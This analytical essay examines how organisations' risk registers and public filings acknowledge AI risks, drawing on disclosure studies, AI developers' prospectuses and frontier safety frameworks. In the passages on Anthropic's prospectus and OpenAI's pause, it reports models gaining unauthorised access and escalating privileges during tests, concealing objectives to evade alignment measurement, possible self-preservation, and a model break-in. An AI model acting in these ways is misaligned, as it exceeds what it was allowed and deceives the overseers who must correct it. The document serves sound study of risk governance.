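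The researchers proposed a set of prompt cards, including one to consider extreme cases. One researcher explained to ten people, mostly hospital staff, how the approach could work for an imagined move to a new hospital building. When asked whether it would help them identify more risks, they gave an average answer of 3.6 out of 5, between neutral and agreement. That is mildly encouraging, but it isn't evidence that better guidance changes what goes into a real register.

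Comparable research inside companies is scarce. *Reconciling risk as threat and opportunity* (Bryce, 2024) uses the testimony of 30 directors to study how boards think about risk. Bryce argues that a board may see risk as a threat, an opportunity or both, and may try to prevent fraud and reputational damage while pursuing mergers and new products. So boards aren't purely defensive, and Power did not claim that they were.

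### Why a snapshot cannot show drift

Power's claim is about change over time, which Huber's registers can't test because they all come from one year. Huber noted that universities revise their registers at least annually, but he didn't follow the revisions. A register full of proxies in 2009 might once have had frank entries about teaching, or the proxies might have been there from the beginning.

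Some evidence suggests the second possibility. Huber reports that the funding council's early guidance already covered adverse publicity, financial losses and poor results in the national research assessment, as well as danger to life during field trips. Universities began developing their own registers after the council had published lists like this for several years, so some of what looks like drift may have come from the original template.

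The auditors' reports do give figures for more than one year.

| Theme | Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Share of all risks | 21% (2013) | 15% (2023) | RSM UK |
| Staffing | Share of all risks | 8% (2019) | 10% (2023) | RSM UK |
| IT | Share of all risks | 6% (2019) | 7% (2023) | RSM UK |
| Research | Share of registers that include it | 47% (three years earlier) | 65% (2025–26) | Uniac |
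| Student wellbeing | Share of registers with a separate entry | Under 20% (2023–24) | 30% (2025–26) | Uniac |

None of this looks like a steady movement toward the most quantifiable risks. The share for finance fell, and more registers included research and student wellbeing. RSM also reported seeing no new risk areas in 2023. But the changes are small, with the increase for research amounting to about four universities in a sample of 20 registers, and the samples weren't necessarily the same universities each time. The series also starts more than a decade after universities had to adopt risk management, so much of any drift could already have happened by then.

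Another weakness of counting themes is that an entry about losing research grants counts as research, just as an entry about false results would. Most of the research entries are still about funding, but someone who saw only the table might think that universities were filling in Huber's empty core.

Uniac's 2024 analysis gives one hint of how registers respond to regulators. Uniac found that risks relating to the Office for Students, the regulator for English universities, had become noticeably less common, and thought this was probably because universities had become familiar with the requirements. On the blame view, entries about a regulator should appear when its demands are new, but it is less obvious why they would later disappear if, as Power feared, an organisation can never safely stop adding to its list.

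A better test would follow the same universities for about twenty years and classify each risk register entry as describing harm to students and research or harm to the institution. The Office for Students took over as regulator in 2018, so researchers could compare how the wording of entries changed afterwards at universities that kept their old scoring scales and at those that adopted a new template.

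## Which AI risks large companies acknowledge

Company risk registers are mostly private, so researchers comparing hundreds of companies have to use public documents, such as annual reports, stock-market filings and statements of AI principles. These are an imperfect guide to what the registers contain, but they show which risks companies are willing to acknowledge publicly.

### What 200 large companies named

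In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. They selected the 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 at random from the next 900. The documents included an annual report from every company and, for some, sustainability reports, ethics codes or AI policies.

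The researchers counted acknowledgements, which they defined as public statements by a company that a risk exists or is relevant to it. A single sentence was enough, even if the company described no response to the risk. A language model classified the relevant passages, and a human reviewer then checked the result for every company and every risk.

Even by this generous standard, 32 of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues report that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Companies in the top 100 named about three risks on average, and the five most commonly named risks accounted for more than half of all acknowledgements. The table lists those five and some others, with experts' estimates of the chance that each will cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030.

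| Risk | Top 100 companies that acknowledge it | Experts' estimate of severe or catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 44% |
| Devaluation of human creativity | 25% | 37% |
| False information | 16% | 52% |
| Environmental harm | 16% | 40% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 54% |
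| Loss of human agency | 4% | 36% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3% | 47% |
| Misalignment | 2% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 53% |
| Power centralisation | 0% | 50% |

"Competitive dynamics" means developers or countries racing to build AI at the expense of safety, and "power centralisation" means the people who control advanced AI gaining too much power. Three of the 24 risks are close to loss of control, which isn't itself on the list. Misalignment includes AI systems that seek power or deceive people. Dangerous capabilities include a system's ability to spread copies of itself. Loss of human agency covers people handing key decisions to AI. No more than four of the 100 largest companies acknowledged any one of these.

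### Severity, vulnerability and responsibility

The expert estimates come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts by many of the same researchers. The survey ran for three rounds in late 2025, and after each round the experts could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They estimated how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030 if organisations took no further AI-specific precautions. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

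The two percentage columns do not rise and fall together, as they would if companies mainly named the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by each measure and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if they are opposite and 0 if they are unrelated. It was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.54 to 0.28. Since there were only 23 risks to compare (the researchers left out the welfare of AI systems because of problems with the data), this is compatible with a weak positive relationship or a moderate negative one. For example, experts gave discrimination and misalignment almost exactly the same chance of severe harm, but companies were about twenty times as likely to acknowledge discrimination.

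The severity measure is rather coarse, though, because the band for "severe" harm starts at $100 million in losses, a small sum for the whole world over five years. A risk that will probably cause many moderate losses can therefore get the same figure as one with a small chance of killing millions. The figures also reflect only what the experts believe. But counting only catastrophic harm doesn't justify the companies' choices. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and competitive dynamics 16.6%, among the highest figures for any risk, and hardly any company mentioned either.

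Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk when experts judged their sector more vulnerable to it. Among the top 100, each step up the experts' five-point vulnerability scale raised the chance that a company acknowledged the risk by 7.4 percentage points (interval 4.0 to 10.8). For example, two-thirds of companies in sectors extremely vulnerable to the devaluation of human creativity acknowledged that risk, compared with 17% in moderately vulnerable sectors. Technology and media companies may explain part of this pattern, because experts considered them extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk and they also write more about AI. Even in extremely vulnerable sectors, companies left 77% of the risks unmentioned.

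The experts had rated how responsible developers, infrastructure providers and companies that merely deploy AI were for dealing with each risk, but companies did not appear more likely to name the risks for which they were most responsible. A sector is vulnerable if its own people, operations and assets would suffer, so companies seem to pay some attention to harm that might come to them and less to harm they might be expected to prevent. This is what the narrow-purpose view would predict.

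### Six years of annual reports

Two other studies follow company documents over time, so they can show drift that a survey from one year can't. For *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched more than 30,000 annual filings by American public companies. The share that mentioned AI in their risk section rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. Jaworski and Sutton found almost the same rise in Britain for *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026). They used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 listed companies, and the share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025.

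Most of these mentions contain little information. Jaworski and Sutton rated a passage as substantive if it explained how the harm could happen and described a concrete response, such as a budget, a deadline or a named control. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met that standard. Most of the others named an area of risk, such as regulation, without explaining the danger or what the company was doing about it. The researchers also looked for descriptions of harm that AI had already caused, and found them in only four of the 9,821 reports.

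The British study also sorted AI risks into ten categories, six of which are in the table. If Power is right about risk management as a whole, fines and bad publicity should take up a growing share of what companies write about AI risks. The table's last two columns divide each figure by the share of all reports that mentioned any AI risk, which was 4.8% in 2022 and 41.2% in 2025.

| Category | All reports, 2022 | All reports, 2025 | Reports that mention AI risk, 2022 | Reports that mention AI risk, 2025 |
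|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic and competitive | 3.1% | 27.4% | 65% | 67% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.6% | 25.7% | 33% | 62% |
| Regulation and compliance | 2.4% | 20.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Reputation and ethics | 2.9% | 15.9% | 60% | 39% |
| Misinformation and deepfakes | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0% | 25% |
| Effects on the workforce | 0.5% | 8.5% | 10% | 21% |

Regulation kept its share, reputation's share fell, and newer subjects such as deepfakes appeared. These changes aren't what one would expect from Power's argument. Cybersecurity gained the most, which could fit the argument because it is easy to count and defend. But AI also made attacks such as phishing cheaper over these years, so companies may have been describing a growing danger. The 2022 percentages come from only about 90 reports.

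The category figures are also rough. Jaworski and Sutton tested the language model by comparing its labels with a person's on 474 passages, dividing the number of labels both had chosen by the number either had chosen. If the person chose "cybersecurity" and the model chose "cybersecurity", "regulation" and "reputation", the score would be one third. The average for risk categories was about the same, at 0.33. The researchers thought many of the model's extra labels were valid, but only one person had labelled the passages, so they had no second person's labels to check this against. The overall rise in mentions is much more reliable, because the model found 97% of the passages about AI risk, and 82% of the passages it flagged were about AI risk.

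None of the ten categories covers loss of control. The closest is operational and technical risk, which is mostly about errors and unreliable outputs, so a company's warning about losing control of an AI system could have been classified there without anyone noticing. To check for missing categories, Jaworski and Sutton had the model generate its own labels for 100 passages. They merged the resulting 107 labels into eight themes, none of which was about AI systems escaping human control. The passages came from only 15 fairly large companies, so this suggests that the subject is rare in British annual reports but can't show that it is absent.

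A comparison of two London markets fits the idea that companies write their reports for an audience that might punish them. Companies on AIM, the market for smaller firms, have to describe their principal risks but are exempt from the stricter governance rules that apply to the Main Market. In 2025, 56% of Main Market reports said that the company was using AI, and 58% mentioned AI as a risk. On AIM, the figures were 30% and 6%. Lighter rules may explain why so few AIM companies mentioned the risk, but these companies are also smaller and may have nobody whose job is to think about AI risk.

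### Whose losses the companies describe

The risk of weapons and cyberattacks is an exception to the claim that companies avoid severe risks. Experts gave it a 50% chance of doing severe or catastrophic harm, yet it was the second most commonly acknowledged of the 24 risks.

The examples that Saeri and colleagues quote show that this exception is weaker than it first appears. The experts were thinking about what AI-assisted weapons and attacks could do to the world, whereas PepsiCo and T-Mobile were worried about attacks on themselves. PepsiCo wrote that AI "may increase our cybersecurity risks", and T-Mobile expected attackers to use AI to get past its defences. Alphabet and Microsoft described how their own models might help an attacker, which is much closer to what the experts had in mind. The study counts both kinds of statement as acknowledgements of the same risk and doesn't give separate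 totals.

Other categories have the same ambiguity. The devaluation of human creativity is meant to cover artists and writers losing their livelihoods. The Japanese trading company Itochu wrote about the harm that cloned voices do to performers, but Disney, Apple and Qualcomm wrote about copyright, including whether they could protect their own work and whether they might infringe someone else's. The mining company Vale acknowledged the risk of disinformation by warning about fake news about itself.

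Competition is the most common category of AI risk in the British reports, where companies worry about adopting AI too slowly or losing customers to rivals that use it better. Yet none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged that a race between developers could make AI less safe. In the sample of 200, only the publisher Wolters Kluwer did, saying that some other companies "may be tempted to cut corners".

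Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a similar emphasis in the American filings. They labelled each sentence about AI risk in 50 companies' filings by hand as legal, competitive, reputational or societal, and gave some sentences more than one label. Among 20 companies picked at random, the average filing had eight sentences on legal risks, six on competitive risks, four on harms to society and one on reputation. The ten largest technology companies had about twice as many sentences on each subject, with the same ranking. The researchers found nothing in the 50 companies' filings about dangerous capabilities or about job losses caused by AI.

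Legal risks, such as fines and lawsuits, are largely secondary risks, so their first place seems to support the blame view. Reputation's last place is harder to reconcile with that view, given how often Huber found reputation in university registers. Falling behind a competitor also fits it poorly, because that is an ordinary business loss that may be nobody's fault. Overall, the filings read more like a list of ways the company could lose money than a list of ways its managers could be blamed. But American law requires companies to report what is material to investors, so managers would have to write about fines whether or not they feared blame.

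Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues noticed that the technology companies also often attributed harms to faulty data or to other people misusing their models, and rarely discussed their own part in building the systems. Meta, for instance, warned that it might have no control over how third parties used AI. This resembles Hood's second way of avoiding blame, which is to make somebody else responsible. Meta's warning may also be true, because a company that releases a model for anyone to download can't supervise everyone who uses it.

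### Lawsuits or numbers

Defensible risks also tend to be quantifiable, so learning which property matters more requires looking at risks that have only one of them.

Discrimination was the most widely acknowledged of the 24 risks, although it is hard to quantify in the way a risk register requires. A company that uses AI to sort job applications can compare the share of men and women who get through, but it can't easily predict how many good candidates the software will reject next year, or what that will cost. However, a rejected applicant can sue, and in many countries a regulator can investigate. Companies can also take recognised precautions, such as testing the software for bias and having a person review its decisions.

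A company can count the jobs it has automated with AI, but the workers it lays off usually have no legal claim against it merely because software replaced them. Only 3% of the top 100 companies acknowledged inequality and unemployment as a risk. Electricity use is also easy to measure, and 16% acknowledged environmental harm, perhaps partly because many large companies already have to report their emissions.

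This suggests that legal exposure does more than measurability to get a risk into public documents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Whose Risks Count?*, starting from harms that had already happened. They collected incidents from public databases and checked whether the company responsible had disclosed that type of risk to American investors. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare filings from before and after the event.

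In half of these cases, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, in which an AI system made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to democracy or to the public's sources of information.

In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, which threatened their income and the freedom of the press. Filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk behind the chatbot's message but omitted the type behind the lost traffic, even though only the lost traffic was quantified.

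Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to differences in who can hold the company to account. A person who suffers discrimination or a breach of privacy can complain, sue or go to a regulator, but when the harm falls on everyone, no single person has a strong case. Misalignment and loss of control would often belong to this second kind, at least until something went badly wrong.

A weakness of the study's method is that it matched incidents to broad types of risk. Almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, so companies had probably foreseen fewer of the incidents than the figures imply. Even if disclosing any AI harm had counted as a match, 26% of the incidents would have remained unmatched.

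The incidents also qualify the earlier suggestion that companies list dangers that have already occurred. In 1,049 cases, the company hadn't disclosed the type of risk beforehand, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of them (about 9%), so precedent alone is evidently not enough. The disasters that Fitzsimmons found in annual reports had derailed companies, whereas many of these incidents hurt outsiders and may have cost the company very little.

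Only 4% of the top 100 companies acknowledged unequal performance, meaning AI that works less well for some groups than others. This complicates the conclusion that the law matters more than numbers. A company can easily measure unequal performance by comparing error rates, and it could face a discrimination claim over the results, so companies should commonly acknowledge this risk whichever matters more. The most likely explanation is that companies use the word "bias" for both unequal performance and discrimination, and Saeri and colleagues usually had to classify it as discrimination.

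Another reason companies acknowledge discrimination is that it has been a standard subject in corporate AI principles for years, and a company writing its own set may copy it from someone else's. Some companies also seem to care about it for its own sake. L'Oréal's code of ethics discusses a skin-care tool that works poorly on certain skin tones, and tells staff they shouldn't sell a product that doesn't serve all consumers. The passage describes a primary risk and doesn't mention legal consequences.

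If legal exposure is the stronger influence, that is only weak evidence against the scoring explanation. Annual reports rarely include a register's scores, and a risk matrix could have removed misalignment from the board's list before anyone began writing the report. It also doesn't help decide between the blame view and the narrow-purpose view, since companies would worry about lawsuits under either.

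Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may also avoid detail because it could be used against them in court, as do Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. A short warning that AI could produce biased results helps protect a company from lawsuits by investors, but admitting that its own hiring software had failed three internal tests would help a rejected applicant sue. The safest course is to mention the risk without giving details, which would explain why 41.2% of British reports mention AI risk and so few explain it. But many companies have only recently begun to use AI, and some may have nothing more specific to say.

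### The companies that build general-purpose models

Supermarkets have a good excuse for not mentioning misalignment, since they don't build advanced AI or know much about how it might fail, but companies that develop general-purpose models have no such excuse. Experts rated these developers' responsibility for dealing with misalignment at 4.9 out of 5, slightly higher than their responsibility for discrimination, at 4.6.

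Thirteen of the top 100 companies were developers of this kind. They acknowledged about eight risks each, far more than other companies did, but had much the same priorities as those companies. Eleven of the 13 acknowledged discrimination and nine acknowledged loss of privacy. Eight acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, four acknowledged dangerous capabilities and only two acknowledged misalignment.

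Those two were Alphabet and IBM. Alphabet wrote in its 2024 safety framework that it might need further measures against "systems acting adversarially against humans". In a guide to the risks of AI agents, IBM warned that such agents might use deception to reach a goal. Both statements come from specialist documents that few shareholders would read, which is some evidence that a company's annual report can leave out risks the company has considered.

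The 13 companies include Alphabet and Meta, but also the chip designer AMD, the electronics company Samsung and the telephone operator China Mobile, for which building general-purpose models is a sideline. A low figure for misalignment is therefore less surprising than it would be among companies whose main business is frontier AI.

The study also omitted some of the places where developers are most likely to discuss the subject. Saeri and colleagues excluded model cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models, to focus on how companies govern AI as a whole. They selected companies by stock-market value, so their sample couldn't include OpenAI or Anthropic, whose shares weren't publicly traded. Both have warned publicly about losing control of AI. If both had joined the other 13 and acknowledged misalignment, the share would have risen from 15% to 27%, still less than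 a third of the share that acknowledged discrimination.

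## How AI developers' prospectuses describe catastrophe

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed a preliminary prospectus for its initial public offering. In it the company warned investors that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Saeri and colleagues had searched public documents from the 100 largest listed companies and found that only two companies acknowledged misalignment, so Anthropic's filing is a useful test of the claim that companies omit catastrophic risks.

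### What American law requires

The prospectus is the main part of a Form S-1, which a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Under Item 105 of the Commission's Regulation S-K, the risk factors section must discuss the material factors that make the shares speculative or risky to buy, and explain briefly how each one affects the company or the shares. Each risk needs its own heading, and risks that could apply to any company go at the end. If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages.

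American courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing how likely it is against how large it would be. This test is close to expected loss, the measure Cox used to judge risk matrices. A rare disaster can therefore be material even if it would score only 5 out of 25 on a matrix.

According to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), risk factors inform investors but also shield companies from later legal claims. If a company leaves out a material risk, people who bought the new shares can sue without proving that it meant to mislead them, so it has a strong reason to list many risks. But it also wants people to buy the shares, which is why Zitelmann, in *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk’s long-term ambitions*, calls the purpose of a prospectus "fundamentally ambivalent".

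### What Anthropic told investors

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public and 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. Many are ordinary business risks. For example, Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments even if customers leave.

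The warnings about catastrophe are surprisingly specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several about Anthropic's use of its own models, which write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour could undermine this work, introduce weaknesses into future models, or lead to models "operating outside of our intended controls". The last is a form of loss of control, and it could happen before any customer had used the model.

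Anthropic also wrote that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline" as a result. This is an unusual thing to tell investors, because it means a good test result next year might be weaker evidence of safety than the same result today.

The company also described things that had already gone wrong. Mills reports that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and changed settings. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Jaworski and Sutton found almost no such admissions of failure in British annual reports.

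### How harm to the public becomes a cost to the company

Item 105 requires a company to explain how each risk affects the company, so a warning about harm to other people has to end by describing harm to the company or its shares. The table shows two of Anthropic's warnings from start to finish. The first comes from ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and the second from Carpenter's blog post *Anthropic's IPO statement* (2026), which quotes page 28 of the filing.

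| Step | An AI system acts on its own | A flaw spreads between models |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The system is misaligned, has a badly specified objective or tries to preserve itself | A current model has a flaw, bias or error |
| What happens next | It takes harmful actions at scale and nobody intervenes | Later models inherit the flaw, which compounds and becomes hard to detect |
| Harm to the public | Implied by "harmful actions" | Not mentioned |
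| Cost to Anthropic | Damage to its reputation, business and finances | Less ability to deploy its most advanced and useful models |

The consequence in the first column is the general one Anthropic gives for the scenarios in its risk section, so a disaster affecting millions of people is listed with much the same consequence as a failed product launch. The second column doesn't mention the public at all. A hidden flaw that grew with each new model could harm a great many users, but the loss Anthropic names is that it might be unable to release its best products.

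Insurance links the two kinds of loss more directly. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that after a catastrophe "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might be able to cover the harm. Investors need to know this because the company would have to pay whatever its insurers didn't. But because of limited liability, the victims or the government would bear any loss beyond the company's assets, and Item 105 doesn't require the company to estimate that amount.

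### What the critics objected to

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, the dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, acknowledges that Anthropic's prospectus covers catastrophe, unemployment, rogue agents and concentrated power. He objects that all these harms appear only "as they might become a cost to Anthropic".

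To show what the prospectus omitted, Chakravorti compared it with a register of 103 AI risks he had assembled with Oxfam. The register includes people in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud, and Kenyan workers who labelled traumatic material. Neither case involved Anthropic, so it's hard to see why its shareholders would need to read about them. His point about skills is better. He says Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, but never mentioned that it might cause workers to lose skills. Claude could easily contribute to that, but the damage would be slow and spread across thousands of employers, none of which would have an obvious claim against Anthropic.

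By law, a prospectus is for investors, so Item 105 gives a company no reason to include a harm that could never cost it anything. Chakravorti partly accepts this, since he asks for a second document, a "Public Risk Statement" on the harms to everyone else, rather than a rewrite of Anthropic's prospectus.

A critic has a stronger case against Anthropic than against most companies, because it is a public benefit corporation. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. So it can't say that harm to strangers is not its concern. But this duty concerns how directors run the company, and doesn't make the risk factors a report to the public.

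Carpenter's claim that every harm appears as a cost is also slightly too strong. He quotes a passage on page 186, well outside the risk factors, in which Anthropic wrote that misaligned systems could corrupt institutions' decisions or do large-scale harm that their operators couldn't see or understand. The sentences he quotes describe harm to society and don't mention Anthropic's own finances.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was more concerned with how Anthropic described extinction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that the company mentioned existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and treated most alignment problems as prosaic. He thought Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company, and that it played down the danger considerably.

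The sentence about extinction supports his point. Anthropic begins it with "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" and then writes that AI could pose an existential risk if developers don't take appropriate precautions. Readers learn that some people at Anthropic are worried, but not whether the company agrees or how likely it thinks extinction is. Anthropic is more direct about lesser dangers. ABC News quotes the company as saying that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, and admitting that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have bypassed them before.

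Still, it is slightly odd that extinction appears at all. It would kill investors whichever shares they held, so it doesn't make Anthropic's shares a worse buy than any other company's, and nobody would be left to sue if Anthropic had omitted it. Investors have a clear financial reason to read about a smaller catastrophe, which could bankrupt Anthropic while other companies survived. Anthropic probably included extinction partly because it had talked about the danger for years.

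### The price of candour

Chakravorti noticed that Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Other researchers have suggested that companies avoid detail for this reason, but here a developer itself says that candour could be expensive. If one of its models injured somebody, the victim's lawyers could use an old blog post to argue that Anthropic had foreseen the danger and released the model anyway.

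Those lawyers have plenty of statements to quote. In September 2026, shortly before the filing, the website The State of AI reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

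The prospectus's sentence about extinction omits both the numbers and the plain "we believe". The State of AI argued that discussing existential risk had previously carried little risk for Anthropic, because it helped the company stand out from its competitors. In a prospectus, however, the directors and the banks selling the shares can be liable for the contents. If fear of lawsuits affected how Anthropic described the danger, one would expect softer wording like this. But the wording could also have an innocent explanation, because employees disagree about these probabilities and adopting one person's guess as the company's official estimate might mislead investors.

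The public statements also made it dangerous to say nothing. If Anthropic left the risk out of its prospectus and a lesser AI disaster ruined the share price, investors could ask why it had omitted something its own staff had been saying in public. A 10% chance over ten years is roughly 1% a year, which for the fictional developer worth $50 billion would be an expected loss of about $500 million a year, ten times the figure in the earlier example. Hubinger was talking about AI in general, not only Anthropic's models, but the company would be destroyed either way.

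So fear of litigation gave Anthropic a reason to mention catastrophe and to word the mention carefully. This supports the earlier suggestion that fear of blame can lead a company to list a catastrophe as well as to omit it. A company whose executives had never mentioned extinction wouldn't face the same pressure, and might reasonably conclude from Anthropic's experience that its executives should keep quiet.

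The litigation warning shows that Anthropic, or at least its lawyers, recognised the legal risk of disclosure, but it doesn't prove that the company has withheld anything. Anthropic still told investors about its models' break-ins and the declining reliability of its alignment measurements, both of which could help someone suing it.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX is the closest comparison, because it bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and filed a prospectus that May. AI accounted for $12.7 billion of SpaceX's $20.7 billion in capital spending in 2025, according to its amended filing, the *S-1/A*. The risk factors in SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) take up about 38 pages, compared with about 94 in Anthropic's filing. Moneywise tallied the risk factors in SpaceX's filing and found that two subjects dominated, one of which was Musk.

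Press coverage of SpaceX's AI warnings focused on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that SpaceX told investors about allegations that people had used its AI products to make nonconsensual explicit images and sexualised images of children. It warned that official inquiries could lead to lawsuits and to losing access to some markets, which had already happened. *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* adds that the company thought Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, might cause trouble with regulators. It had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about Grok's images.

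Swift (2026) called the legal and regulatory disclosures "unvarnished" in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, so SpaceX wasn't hiding the subject. These harms are serious, but they have identifiable victims, which Allmendinger and colleagues thought made companies readier to disclose a harm. An accountant can also estimate what the lawsuits might cost.

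Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in its risk factors. If Mills is right, SpaceX had not issued a comparable warning about extinction five months earlier. SpaceX may still have covered misalignment or unreliable models in milder terms, so the comparison is better evidence of a difference in emphasis than of SpaceX leaving those risks out.

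OpenAI would be a more useful comparison because it has also warned publicly about losing control of AI. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that OpenAI had submitted a Form S-1 in June. But the submission was confidential, so outsiders can't compare its wording with Anthropic's.

Anthropic and SpaceX both wrote under Item 105, so the rule alone can't explain why they emphasised different dangers. Part of the explanation is their histories. Grok had already attracted investigations in several places, and Anthropic had spent years presenting itself as the cautious developer. The two may also have differed in how many people they employed to think about catastrophe. According to a page from the advocacy group Encode AI, a letter cited a Washington Post report that xAI had only "two or three" people working on safety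 in January 2026. A company with so few safety staff could leave out loss of control by oversight.

The narrow-purpose view fits the two filings best. As the law requires, both companies described harm to other people largely in terms of how it could hurt the company, and a catastrophe big enough to ruin Anthropic is one of those risks. Fear of blame probably explains some of the wording, especially the sentence that attributes fears of extinction to unnamed people. It doesn't explain as well why Anthropic volunteered that its alignment measurements may become less reliable, although its lawyers may have judged that hiding this would be worse.

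Anthropic's prospectus only indirectly supports the view that scoring pushes rare catastrophes out of risk registers. A prospectus doesn't score likelihood, so a rare catastrophe can't be left out for scoring 1 out of 5, and Anthropic's did include one, loss of control. The company's internal register would be a much better test. If loss of control is near the bottom there with a score of 5 (1 for likelihood times 5 for impact), while the prospectus devotes pages to it, the scoring scale is probably the reason.

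## Whether AI developers' safety frameworks escape the pattern

Several AI developers keep a second list for catastrophic risks only and publish it as a safety framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with such a framework, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. If ordinary registers omit catastrophes because familiar risks crowd them out, a separate list might solve the problem.

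### How a capability threshold works

Phishing and fines can't fill the list of risks in a safety framework like OpenAI's because the threshold for harm is too high. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Reputational damage doesn't count, so an embarrassing chatbot wouldn't qualify even if it were expected to cause months of bad press.

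OpenAI then describes the capabilities a model would need for the harm to become realistic. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make one without human help when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI won't release a High model until it has adequate safeguards. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified them.

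The procedure has some of the same parts as a risk register. A "Capabilities Report" describes what the model could do if it rarely refused, which is close to an inherent risk score. A "Safeguards Report" then assesses the residual risk. But the procedure doesn't require multiplying likelihood by impact, so a rare catastrophe can't be ranked low with a score of 5. With a capability threshold, the company only has to decide whether the model can do the dangerous thing, and doesn't need to estimate a yearly probability of harm before it acts.

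Uncertainty also counts in favour of precautions. A manager might leave a risk off a register because the evidence is thin, but OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. It did so in August 2026 with Astra, a model it was developing, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

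Eleven days later, the company reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Some Astra training continued under stricter controls, and the pause was also a response to a break-in by another OpenAI model. Still, the company delayed training and devoted substantial computing power to monitoring, which is better evidence of concern than an extra line in a register.

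### What the three frameworks cover

The three leading developers have chosen to cover different risks. The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Misuse, misalignment, automated AI research |
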